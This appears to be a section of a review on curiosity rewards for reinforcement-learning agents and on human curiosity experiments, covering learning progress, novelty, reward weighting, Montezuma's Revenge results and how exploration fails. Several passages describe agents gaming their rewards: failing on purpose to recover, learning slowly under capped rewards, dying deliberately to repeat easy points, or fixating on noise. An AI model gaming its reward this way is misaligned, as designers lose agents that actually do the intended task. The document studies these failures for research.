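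People came to like music more over 28 hearings, which fits the theory if their liking depended on beauty rather than interest. But the theory would also have fit a decline in liking, if liking depended on interest. To test the theory, researchers would have to decide in advance whether a rating measures beauty or interest, and estimate how well each listener compresses the music.

In 2010 Moshe Looks raised an objection to compression progress as a reward, based on pseudorandomness. A short program can turn a starting number, or seed, into a million digits that look random. An observer who works out the program and a 100-bit seed can replace millions of bits with a few thousand at most, which is enormous compression progress. An agent rewarded for compression progress might therefore prefer the digits to a novel or a piece of music, though most people would find them far less interesting.

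Information gain would reward this discovery far less. An observer who knew how the program worked and lacked only the seed had at most 100 bits to learn. An ideal observer would have identified the seed after a few dozen digits and learned nothing from the rest. Compression progress is larger because real observers have limited computing power and can learn by thinking. It therefore better describes the pleasure of solving a chess problem, where the board shows everything from the start, but for the same reason it is open to Looks's objection.

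### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed Learning Progress Monitoring, a learning-progress reward for agents that see images. It uses two networks. One predicts the next image, and the other predicts how large an error the first would have made before its latest round of training. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, with both on a logarithmic scale. If the first network has learned something, its new error is smaller than the predicted old one and the reward is positive. On a screen of random noise, the new error is sometimes above and sometimes below the prediction, so the rewards should average out to about zero.

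It would be simpler to keep a copy of the old predictor and run it on the same image. The team shows that the resulting reward can be negative even when the agent has gained information, because a particular old predictor may happen to have done well. They call their own reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but they prove only that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, it is at least proportional to the gain and is zero when the gain is zero. This does not guarantee that a larger gain always brings a larger reward.

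The first test of the method used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A rival method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it gave higher rewards for the random digits. Another rival, which rewards an agent for images unlike those in its memory, gave higher rewards for the random digits throughout.

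The next test used a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. One version had no noise, one had a wall that showed random pixels, and one let the agent see a random photograph by standing still. Averaged across the three versions, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,348 places, about 95 more than agents using the next best method. Their advantage came from the noisy versions. In the maze without noise, agents using the method that compares images with memory visited slightly more places (1,276) than those using Learning Progress Monitoring (about 1,269).

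The same trade-off is clearer in *MountainCar*, a simulation of a car in a valley. The table gives the average share of possible positions and speeds that agents reached over five runs, with and without an extra action that produced random observations.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
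| Prediction error, using an encoder trained to infer actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Errors in copying a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |

With noise, the results for Learning Progress Monitoring had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points, so its lead over disagreement is uncertain, but its lead over prediction error is clear. Without noise, rewarding prediction errors directly works better than rewarding a reduction in them.

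The method also did well in games with scores. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, while agents rewarded for errors in copying a random network needed about 50 million. The reward faded as the agent ran out of things to learn in one part of the game, and jumped when it reached a new part.

### Learning without changing the network

Computing learning progress usually means training a network repeatedly while the agent explores. Elmoznino and colleagues investigated whether in-context learning could replace this training. A model that learns in context predicts better as it gets more examples in its input, without any change to its weights. Large language models do this when given examples in a prompt.

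The team proposed a reward based on later predictions. The program has the model predict the rest of an episode twice, with and without a particular observation in its input, and rewards the agent for the difference. For the first toss of our coin, this reward averages only 0.074 bits if there is one more toss to predict, because the agent has little chance to use what it has learned. With ten more tosses it averages 0.309 bits, and with more it approaches the true expected gain of 0.311 bits.

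This works for coins because earlier tosses affect predictions of later ones only by revealing what kind of coin it is. In most worlds, what happens next also depends on the current state. Suppose someone tosses a coin known to be fair, leaves it lying for one step, and then tosses it again. Seeing how it lands lets the model predict the next view perfectly, so the agent earns 1 bit from each toss forever without learning anything about how the world works. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that in partly random worlds where what happens next depends on the current state, no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions is guaranteed to equal information gain on average.

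Ordinary learning progress is hard to calculate for a different reason. The program needs to know how the updated model would have predicted the same event from the same starting state. With coin tosses, it can add the result to the model's input and get the probability of the same result on another toss. In general, though, the program cannot return the world to its earlier state, and the model's predictions alone do not separate what the model has learned from the state it is in.

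The team ran experiments only in the simpler kind of world. In one experiment, an agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were much noisier in some squares of a checkerboard than in others. Agents rewarded for surprise went to the noisy squares, and their results got worse over training even as their reward rose. They learned less about the function than agents that measured at random. Agents rewarded for learning progress or with the new reward did as well as agents trained directly to estimate the function.

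In another experiment, agents played *Mastermind*, in which a player guesses a secret sequence of colours and learns how many are right. Without noise, rewarding surprise worked nearly perfectly. The experimenters then made one colour in each game unreliable by having the program replace it with a random colour before scoring the guess. Agents rewarded for surprise now did worse than random guessing, while the other two rewards still worked well. Results were similar in a game about how potions change stones.

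The proofs assume that the model predicts as well as an ideal Bayesian would. Elmoznino and colleagues note that large models trained on general data are often poorly calibrated, and that a model trained on random actions predicts less well once an agent starts choosing informative ones. The model can also process only a limited amount of input at once, which limits how long an agent can keep learning this way.

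### People choosing what to learn

Kaplan and Oudeyer proposed that the human brain also monitors learning progress and uses it to decide what to pursue. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested this online with 382 people in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*. Participants guessed which of two foods each cartoon monster liked and found out immediately whether they were right. The food depended on a single feature in two of the four monster families and on a combination of two features in the third, and it was random in the fourth.

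Everyone practised each family 15 times and then chose freely among them for 250 trials. The experimenters told 196 people to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end, and told the other 186 to choose as they liked. Those preparing for the test spent 37 per cent of their time on the random family, which nobody could learn, compared with 23 per cent for the others.

To predict each choice, the researchers scored every family on the person's percentage of correct guesses over the last 15 attempts and on how much that percentage had changed from the earlier to the later part of those attempts. A model with both quantities fitted better than models with either one alone for 71 per cent of the people who expected a test and 74 per cent of the rest, even after a penalty for its extra parameter.

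This is good evidence that progress affects what people choose, but weaker evidence that people generally seek it. The average weight on progress was close to zero in both groups (0.06 and 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.64), so many people probably had a negative weight and moved away from families they were improving on. Of the people whose choices depended mainly on progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought difficulty. Seeking progress may have helped them learn. But people who stuck with a learnable family for some other reason would also have made progress there, which could have given them a positive weight on progress even if they weren't seeking it.

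Infants can't choose among games, so researchers measure when they look away. *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (De Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from 2020 in which eight-month-olds watched a shape disappear from the middle of a screen and reappear in one of four places. In each sequence, the shape reappeared in one favoured place 60, 80 or 100 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated the information gain from each appearance, which is how much it should change an ideal learner's expectations. For example, if one appearance raises the probability of its location from 25 to 40 per cent and lowers the other three to 20 per cent each, the gain is 0.08 bits. Information gain predicted the infants' looking better than surprise or predictability did.

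De Boer and colleagues later combined these infants with others who had done the same task, so their study is not an independent replication. Infants looked longer at appearances that offered more information (p = 0.002), and surprise had no reliable effect after controlling for information gain (p = 0.37). However, infants also looked longer when the sequence was less predictable, which the 2020 experiment had not found. The link with later intelligence mentioned in the paper's title is less secure. The team found no link in the linear analysis they had planned in advance, but did find one when they fitted a more flexible curve.

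### Novelty and progress together

Some studies have found that novelty predicts people's choices better than progress does. In a 2014 study, adults chose among 64 games of varying difficulty and reported how much they were improving. Their reports did not predict which games they chose. Participants tended to move from easier to harder games and to prefer new ones.

People may not report their own learning progress accurately, so Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, calculated it from each person's guesses. The 55 participants tried to guess where each of three characters hiding behind a long hedge would reappear. One character's position varied widely around an average that rarely changed, another's varied little around an average that changed often, and the third was in between. Participants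 could switch characters whenever they liked and were not rewarded for guessing well.

The researchers analysed separately when people left a character and which one they chose next. A one-standard-deviation increase in progress made people about 12 per cent less likely to leave, while novelty had no significant effect (p = 0.09). When people chose their next character, a one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied a character's odds of being chosen by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress. The effect of novelty weakened as the game went on.

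So the same people can use learning progress to decide whether to continue and novelty to decide what to try next. This makes sense if they can measure progress only on something they have already tried. Until then, novelty is a reasonable sign that there may be something to learn, but it becomes less useful as they gain experience with each option.

Differences between tasks may explain much of the remaining disagreement. In the Lausanne maze, where novelty predicted choices best, people were looking for a goal, and the 50 random pictures stayed rare however long they explored. They got no feedback on how well they were learning. In the monster game, everyone had practised every family before the free choices began, and feedback after each guess made progress easy to notice.

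The studies also measured different things. The maze study compared novelty with information gain about where each action led, not with a rising success rate. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model because a family's familiarity in their game depended only on how often a person had already chosen it, so using familiarity to explain choices would have been circular. When they added familiarity as a check, progress still helped predict choices. A fair comparison would need a task in which novelty, information gain and improvement in performance vary independently.

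### Why progress is hard to measure

The best way to divide study time depends on how quickly each subject will become easier, which a learner cannot know beforehand. *The Curious U* describes learning progress as an easily computed approximation to the best solution, which works as long as recent improvement predicts future improvement. Recent improvement is a poor predictor for a skill that takes weeks of practice before any improvement shows, and an agent that relied on learning progress alone would give up too soon.

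People, including infants, may avoid this problem by forming expectations about what will be informative. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* cites evidence that people become curious partly because they judge that more exploration is likely to teach them something. *Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence* proposes that infants who see many sequences of the same kind learn that the first few events are the most informative and give later ones less weight.

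Recent progress is also hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose someone guesses 15 times what monsters eat, when the food is random. The success rates of the first seven guesses and the last eight will typically differ by about 20 percentage points by chance. With 150 guesses, the difference shrinks to about 6 points, but by then the person has spent ten times as long on something they cannot learn. Poli and colleagues compared the error on each trial only with the error on the trial before, which makes their measure especially noisy. This may be one reason its effects were small.

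Researchers also disagree about how an agent should respond when its performance gets worse. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that an agent should explore more when its errors rise, because the task may have changed or the agent may have forgotten how to do it. If its error rate jumps from 10 to 40 per cent, ordinary learning progress is −30 points, and the agent avoids the task just when it has something to learn. They would use the absolute value, +30. They cite an experiment in which people made exploratory responses 5 per cent of the time in a stable task, and 40 per cent of the time three or four trials after it changed. In an arithmetic task, absolute progress also explained people's behaviour better than ordinary progress did.

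But taking absolute values makes noise somewhat rewarding again. When someone guesses about random monsters, gains and losses in the success rate cancel out over time, so ordinary progress averages zero. Absolute progress counts both as positive, so it would average about 20 points for as long as the person kept guessing. An agent rewarded this way needs to average over long periods or find some other way to recognise chance fluctuations. It could also earn rewards by failing on purpose and then recovering, which would yield no overall gain under ordinary progress.

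An agent rewarded for progress usually gains nothing by learning slowly to make the reward last. If progress is the fall in the logarithm of the error, reducing the error from 0.8 to 0.1 is worth log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whether it takes one step or thirty. Agents that give later rewards less weight do better by learning fast. If the weight falls by 1 per cent at each step, 3 bits spread evenly over thirty steps are worth only 2.6 bits.

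Engineers often cap rewards to keep training stable, but a cap can favor slow learning. If halving the error earns 1 bit and rewards are capped at 1 bit per step, an agent that cut its error from 0.8 to 0.1 in one step would receive 1 bit, while one that halved it in each of three steps would receive 3. An agent that could influence its own training would therefore earn more by learning slowly.

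## Building a curiosity reward for a learning agent

Someone who has decided to reward novelty, surprise or learning progress still has other choices to make, including whether to cap the reward.

### What to count, and for how long

The agent can count or predict raw pixels, features that a network extracts from them, or only those features that the agent's actions affect. Using pixels requires no judgement about what matters, but works badly when irrelevant details keep changing. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an extreme example, a maze in which every piece of wall takes one of five colours at random at each step. A hundred pieces of wall can be coloured in about 10⁷⁰ ways, so an agent that compares pixels will probably never see the same image twice.

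Their agent, also called Never Give Up, can ignore the colours because it uses an encoder trained to infer the agent's actions, like the one Pathak and colleagues used. Using the output of a fixed random network as the features takes less computation. Burda and colleagues report that predicting random features typically works as well as predicting any others, but a random network has no particular tendency to filter out changing colours.

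The designer also chooses how long the agent remembers. With a lifetime memory, the bonus for a familiar room eventually disappears, even if the room has a door that the agent has never opened. With a memory that lasts one episode, the agent can try to reach every state after each reset, according to *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. But a room it entered thousands of times in earlier episodes earns the same bonus as one it has never entered.

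Never Give Up multiplies a reward based on episodic memory by a number based on lifetime memory. The episodic reward is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of very similar states so far in the episode. The lifetime multiplier depends on the error in copying a random network. It is 1 for an average error and 3 for an error two standard deviations above average. The program keeps it between 1 and 5, so it can raise the episodic reward but never lower it. If the agent has met four near-identical states in this episode, it receives 0.5 for an image that has become familiar over its lifetime and 1.5 for one with a multiplier of 3.

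### How large the bonus should be

Prediction errors can be large in one game and tiny in another, and they usually shrink as the agent learns. To use the same settings in every game, Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the agent's total intrinsic reward varies. If this estimate covers all of training, the bonus still fades as the errors shrink. If it covers only recent steps, the division magnifies small errors, and an agent with nothing left to learn keeps earning rewards for whatever errors remain, including noise.

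A count-based bonus shrinks at a rate fixed in advance. Bellemare and colleagues used 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the pseudo-count. This gives 0.5 for a completely new image, 0.05 when N is 1 and 0.005 when N is 100. They chose the weight of 0.05 after trying a few values.

The weight on the bonus can determine whether the agent ever goes to the goal. Suppose the discount is 0.99, which takes 1 per cent off a reward for each step of waiting. A noisy television that gives a bonus of 1 at every step is then worth 100 before weighting, like the endless coin tosses. A goal worth 10 that is 50 steps away and ends the episode has a present value of 10 × 0.99⁵⁰ = 6.05. If we ignore any bonuses on the way, heading for the goal is better only if the weight is below about 0.06.

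| Case | Value of the source | Value of the goal | Goal wins if the weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 6.05 | 0.06 |
| Goal 200 steps away | 100 | 1.34 | 0.013 |
| Bonus shrinks as 1/√N | 16.4 | 6.05 | 0.37 |
| Discount of 0.999 for the goal only | 100 | 9.51 | 0.095 |
| Discount of 0.999 for both | 1,000 | 9.51 | 0.0095 |

The safe weight therefore depends on how far away the goal is, which the designer often doesn't know. A very low weight doesn't solve this, because the agent may settle for the first small reward it finds. The last two rows fit what Burda and colleagues found in a real game. Raising the discount factor for the score from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising the discount factor for the bonus as well made it worse.

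Never Give Up trains one network to follow 32 policies, with weights on the curiosity reward that range from zero to a chosen maximum. The policy with the largest weight has a discount factor of 0.99, and the one with zero weight, which is trained only to score points, has a discount factor of 0.997. After training, engineers can turn off exploration by using the zero-weight policy, which has also learned from what the other policies found.

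This agent spends equal time on each policy, although some games need much more exploration than others. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) added a program that picks a policy at the start of each episode. It favours policies that have recently earned the most points, so the game score in effect sets the weight on curiosity. It also often picks at random, so that it can detect when a different policy has become better.

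### One estimate or two

An agent can learn one estimate of all future reward, or learn separate estimates for the score and the bonus and add them. With separate estimates, the designer can discount the two rewards differently and choose what happens to each when a game ends.

Burda and colleagues counted future points only up to "game over" but counted future bonuses across games. Their example is a player attempting a difficult jump to reach a secret room. If she fails, the main penalty is the boredom of replaying the beginning. An agent that expected no more bonuses after a failure would be too cautious. If points also carried over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

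Agents explored more rooms when the bonuses continued after a game ended, though their average scores were similar. When both rewards stopped at the end of a game, agents with two estimates did slightly worse than agents with one, which the team had not expected. Agent57 uses two separate networks, because a single network can struggle when one reward is much larger, rarer or noisier than the other. In theory, the two networks maximise the same weighted sum as one would, but the Agent57 team reports that training was more stable across a wide range of bonus sizes.

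### Collecting the bonus or planning for it

The agents described so far receive a bonus on arrival and gradually learn which earlier actions led to it. By the time they do, the bonus may have shrunk. An agent with a model of its world can instead calculate where bonuses remain and replan after every step.

In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) simulated agents that plan this way in worlds with 100 states. An agent assumes an untried action is equally likely to lead to any state, so any result carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of surprise. If the action gives the same result a second time, that result carries only about 1 bit. An agent rewarded for surprise can therefore plan a route to an untried action several steps away.

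Planning depends on the quality of the model, and Never Give Up describes models built from images as resource-intensive and error-prone. A model's starting assumptions can also discourage exploration. Gruaz and colleagues rewarded some agents for empowerment, which here means being in a state where the available actions have varied but predictable results. The model treated untried actions as unpredictable, so the agents expected little reward in unexplored places and mostly stayed where they had already been.

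### A bonus that cancels out

The shaping bonuses that Kakade and Dayan discussed in connection with dopamine leave the best policy unchanged. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount. Over an endless route, the discounted payments add up to −Φ(start), because every later potential is added once and subtracted once. The same is true of a route that ends, provided that the final state has a potential of zero. The bonus therefore changes the total for every policy by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

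Suppose the starting state has a potential of 2, a noisy television has a potential of 5, and the discount is 0.99. Going to the television gives a reward of 0.99 × 5 − 2 = 2.95. Each further step in front of it gives a reward of −0.05, and an endless series of these, starting one step later, adds up to −4.95 after discounting. The total is −2, the same as the agent would get from any other endless route.

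The drawback is that the agent has no lasting reason to explore. If it has found no extrinsic reward, staying at home appears as good as any other policy. Shaping can still help an agent that learns by trial and error, because the agent responds to the 2.95 before it has learned about the later losses. Shaping would not guide an agent that planned the whole route correctly.

The designer also has to know which states are promising, and engineers often use curiosity rewards because they don't know this. Novelty could serve as the potential, but the agent would then lose all the reward it had earned for finding new places. Never Give Up avoids this problem by training one policy with zero weight on the curiosity reward alongside others that are rewarded for exploring. The engineers finally use the zero-weight policy, which gets no curiosity reward for watching the television instead of pursuing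 the goal. The drawback is that they have to train many policies.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* was the best-known test of exploration bonuses. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the steps needed to earn the first points include climbing three ladders, jumping onto a pole and a platform, and avoiding an enemy to reach a key. An early agent called DQN, which explored by occasionally acting at random, scored nothing in 200 million frames.

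Exploration was difficult, and so was learning from rare successes. Burda and colleagues note that even a random player finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps, and that later agents without a special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500.

| Method | Average score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error as a bonus | 400 | About 2 billion frames |
| No bonus | 2,497 | About 2 billion frames |
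| Pseudo-counts | 3,700 | Best run reached 6,600 within 100 million frames |
| Average human player | 4,753 | |
| Errors in copying a random network | 8,152 | About 2 billion frames |
| Go-Explore | 43,763 | No knowledge of the game built in |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 666,474 | Best run scored over 18 million |

Agents using pseudo-counts learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues also tried starting the agent with high estimates for every action, which helped in *Freeway* but did little in this game.

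Burda and colleagues made their test harder by randomly repeating some of the agent's actions, so that it could not memorise a route. These repeats also explain why rewarding prediction errors worked so badly. The agent kept going back and forth between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway.

The bonus for errors in copying a random network worked well on its own. Four of five agents that received no reward for points still reached a best score of 6,700, because they needed keys to get into new rooms and opening doors earns points. But the agents that also received points rarely finished the level. It has six doors and only four keys, any of which opens any door. The last two doors are on the way out, so an agent must save two keys for them by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors earns points at once, and the bonus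 was too small to outweigh those points.

Never Give Up doubled the performance of its base agent in hard exploration games. It averaged 8,400 points in *Pitfall!*, one of these games, and was the first agent to score there without human demonstrations or hand-designed features. Agent57 was the first to beat the standard human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, including *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Agent57 needed an enormous amount of training to do so. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) gives its average score in the game *Alien* as 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion. MEME, a later agent, scored 83,683 after 1 billion. Hou and colleagues rebuilt Never Give Up to compare it with Learning Progress Monitoring, and their version scored zero in *Montezuma's Revenge* in 50 million steps. That was a short run for such an agent, and they had to work from the published description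 because there was no official code.

*Go-Explore* (2019) achieved much higher scores without using a bonus. The program keeps an archive of the places it has reached and how it got there. It picks one, returns to it by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there at random. A network then learns to imitate the best runs. One version used knowledge of the game, such as the character's position and room, to tell places apart. Go-Explore's scores aren't directly comparable with those of agents that had to play from the beginning every time.

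*First return, then explore* (2020) describes later versions of Go-Explore, including one in which the agent plays its way back instead of restoring a saved game. Go-Explore scored well above the human record of 1.2 million, but only after the experimenters fixed a bug that turned a score above 1 million into a penalty of 1 million. The agent that played its way back had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards. It often reached the treasure room on its last life, when another bug kept it from going on to the next level. The experimenters solved this by ending each of its games at the first death.

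The table is a poor ranking of intrinsic rewards because the agents also differed in training time, access to saved games and knowledge of the game. The comparisons within Burda and colleagues' study are more informative. They show that adding a bonus can more than triple the score, but a poorly chosen one can result in a lower score than using no bonus.

### Combining rewards

In *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration*, Yamani, Williams and MacDonald (2026) trained agents to control simulated machines and bodies from images. One network compresses each image into 200 numbers and then reconstructs it, and the reconstruction error measures the image's novelty. Surprise is the error in predicting the 200 numbers for the next image. The program adds novelty and surprise, then uses the sum as a bonus reward and to choose which past experiences the agent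 retrains on most often.

Choosing what to retrain on changes how the agent learns but not what it is rewarded for, so it cannot make watching a television more rewarding than reaching the goal. Across five tasks, with five runs of each method per task, using the sum of novelty and surprise both to guide retraining and as a reward bonus gave the best results overall. When the experimenters separated the two signals, novelty was the better guide to retraining in most tasks. Adding surprise as a bonus generally made little difference, but it worsened performance in a task where a simulated animal had to run fast.

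The results support retraining on novel experiences more clearly than they support rewarding surprise. The team added novelty and surprise without weighting them, but the two measures have different scales, so they are not necessarily equally important. The paper suggests adjusting the balance during training. None of the tasks included a noisy television, whose random dots would probably keep counting as novel because they are hard to compress into 200 numbers.

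Gruaz and colleagues asked which reward suits which kind of world. They generated mazes of corridors and rooms. Some rooms were easy to enter but hard to leave, some led to many distant places, and in others the agent's actions had random results. They compared six rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and empowerment, in 135 classes of maze.

On average, information gain was best for discovering every state and building an accurate model, while novelty was best for visiting all states evenly. As a result, agents rewarded for information gain were quickest to find food or money that had been there from the start, and to reach it when the experimenters announced its location later. Agents rewarded for novelty were quickest to find food or money that appeared later without warning, because they kept returning to every state.

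The maze's layout also affected how well novelty worked as a reward. In mazes with many connections back to a trap, agents that tried every action kept returning to the trap, and novelty was a better guide. In mazes with many branches, agents rewarded for novelty did badly because they headed for known places they had rarely visited and left other branches untried. The first Lausanne maze, in which novelty best predicted people's choices, was a single path with traps. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating that experiment in a branching maze, since people might explore differently there.

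An equally weighted sum of novelty and information gain came close to the best result on every measure in every class of maze. The two rewards compensate for each other's weaknesses. Information gain leads the agent to try new actions, but this reward disappears once the agent knows the maze. The agent then behaves randomly. Novelty keeps it moving around. Agents rewarded for surprise eventually spent much of their time in the rooms with random results.

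These agents had perfect memories and planned efficiently in small worlds, so the same mixture might not work as well for a network that learns from images. The random rooms were also a mild test of how the agents handle noise, because they kept returning the agent to the same few states, unlike a television whose pictures never repeat.

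## How curiosity rewards fail

An agent with a curiosity reward can go wrong in three ways. It may fail to learn the behaviour that the reward favours. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour, which is the only one of the three problems that a better reward helps to fix. Or the agent may explore as its designers intended and suffer harm that it cannot undo.

### Losing the way to the frontier

Most curiosity rewards run out, because each visit to a place lowers the reward for the next. *Go-Explore* calls one failure that can follow "detachment". Suppose an agent starts each episode between two mazes, happens to explore the western one first, and learns to get halfway through. Then a few random moves take it into the eastern maze, which is full of fresh reward. By the time it has explored the eastern maze, it has forgotten how to get back to where it stopped in the western one, because neural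 networks tend to lose skills they are no longer trained on.

Half of the western maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already used up the reward along the path to it. With a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of visits, a corridor that the agent has walked 10,000 times gives a reward of 0.01 per step. The next new room would give 1, but an agent that learns only from rewards it receives will not learn this until it gets there, and 0.01 per step gives it little reason to go.

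An agent shows detachment when its bonus has run out and it has stopped finding new places, although it once reached the edge of unexplored territory. Letting the bonus grow back does not fix this, because an agent with two mazes to explore can return to the western one, forget the eastern one and alternate forever. Retraining on stored experience could help, but the store would have to be very large, which makes training less stable. An agent that plans with a good model of its world should be less vulnerable to detachment.

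An agent can also fail to return to a place even when it has learned the way. Engineers usually make agents take some random actions to find new places, because a bonus can't reward a place until the agent has reached it. But random actions also disrupt the journey back, a problem the Go-Explore team calls derailment. If a ledge is 100 precise moves away and the agent makes a wrong move on 5 per cent of steps, it will reach the ledge on 0.6 per cent of attempts. With wrong moves on 1 per cent of steps, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, but at that rate it hardly explores after arriving. Starting with a lot of randomness and reducing it during training has the same drawback, because by the time the agent can reach the ledge reliably, it has almost stopped taking random actions.

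Ideally the network would act decisively in familiar places and try things out in new ones. *First return, then explore* points out that networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike any they have trained on, so the network will not reliably do this.

The same team looked for derailment in a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only for succeeding. An agent with a count-based bonus trained for a billion frames and never succeeded. In all 20 runs it discovered how to touch the object and get both grippers around it, but in 18 of them it had gripped the object at most a tenth as often as it had touched it. Derailment would produce a sharp drop in counts from one step to the next, but so would difficulty in learning to grasp, so the counts do not prove that random actions were to blame.

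Go-Explore found ways to fill all four shelves using about a fiftieth of the frames. Its archive of places prevents detachment, and returning to a place before experimenting prevents derailment. The simplest version requires a second stage of training and the ability to restore saved states, which is impossible with a real robot. Engineers must also decide which states to treat as the same place. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, one version shrank each frame to 11 by 8 grey pixels. Grouping states too finely fills the archive with near-duplicates, while grouping them too coarsely means the program treats new places as old ones.

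### Getting what the reward favours

The agent rewarded for prediction errors in *Montezuma's Revenge* kept crossing between two rooms because the crossings gave it a steady source of surprise, even though the game has no noisy television. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*. The same reward can lower scores in one game and greatly raise them in another. In *Private Eye*, this agent averaged 33 points, compared with 105 for an agent with no bonus, but in *Venture* it averaged 1,712, while the agent with no bonus scored nothing.

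Self-made novelty can be told apart from detachment because the bonus stays high while the agent stops finding new places. Rewarding errors in copying a random network removes the doorway's appeal, since both rooms soon become familiar. Rewarding learning progress should remove it too, though the version that Hou and colleagues designed needs a second network. Their proofs assume that the noise added to each image follows a bell curve. They do not cover the doorway, where the agent sees one of two quite different rooms, but the method may still work there.

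Agents rewarded for their copying errors had a different weakness, an attraction to skulls and laser gates. Burda and colleagues tentatively suggested that this arose because dangerous moments are rare. A record of one episode fits this explanation, as the bonus jumped when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy or picked up something useful.

Danger may help keep a state rare, because an agent that often dies beside a skull spends little time there. Dying also carried little penalty for these agents, since their designers let future bonuses carry over from one game to the next.

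Adding a penalty to discourage damage can stop exploration altogether. *Go-Explore* gives the example of a robot searching a disaster area for survivors. At first, the robot is much more likely to damage itself than to find anyone, so if it loses reward for damage, it may learn to stay where it is. Similarly, in *Pitfall!*, where many actions lose a few points and rewards are very rare, ordinary reinforcement learning agents learned to stand still or pace near the start.

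Curiosity can also make an agent neglect a task it has learned to do. The agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the bonus alone sometimes scored well, but not consistently, because they had no reason to repeat an action once it had become routine. If the score drops during training but the bonus does not, the agent may be neglecting the task. Giving the bonus less weight reduces neglect but also reduces exploration. Never Give Up avoids this trade-off by training a separate policy on points alone.

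### Harm that cannot be undone

An agent that dies in a video game starts again. Much of reinforcement learning theory similarly assumes ergodicity, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) works out what can happen without this assumption.

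Asymptotic optimality is a demanding guarantee. It requires that, in any world whose probabilities a computer could calculate, an agent's expected reward eventually approach the best it could get from its current position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore meets the guarantee if it does as well as anything could from there.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, a lever is always within reach, and the agent pulls it 20 times and never again. Imagine a world identical to the real one except that the 21st pull brings the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes that pull, so it cannot tell the two worlds apart and behaves the same in both. In the imagined world, it gets less than the maximum reward when one more pull would have secured it, which breaks the guarantee. To keep the guarantee, the agent must keep pulling the lever occasionally, forever. The same argument applies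 to every sequence of actions that a program could specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

Some of those sequences may be deadly. If each attempt at one has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent is certain either to be destroyed or to reach a point after which it has no recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many other abilities to lose every such opportunity. They accept that the word would not suit a chess program, which never had the opportunity. They prove a similar result for agents that meet the guarantee only on average over time.

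The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also assumes that the agent initially treats every computable world as possible, so it does not apply to an agent whose designers have built in the knowledge that water will ruin it. The theorem also doesn't limit how long destruction takes, which could be longer than anyone would ever run the agent.

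Curiosity rewards are relevant to the argument because seeking information gain is one of the few known ways to meet the guarantee. Two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore this way, and all three end up destroyed or incapacitated even if near-maximal reward is available. A reward for information gain therefore does not make exploration safe. An ordinary exploration bonus does not provide the guarantee, so the theorem does not show that the agents in the Atari experiments would eventually destroy themselves, though they could still fall into a trap.

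An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up the guarantee and deciding at some point that exploring is no longer worthwhile. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either never gives a reward or starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time and continues from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to "never", and future rewards lose 10 per cent of their value with each step. Trying the uncertain button on the first step is worth 0.5875, slightly more than the 0.5 from never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability of "never" is about 99 per cent and a later try is worth at most 0.455. An agent that maximises its expected reward then stops trying the button, so it will not find out if the rewards start at step 500.

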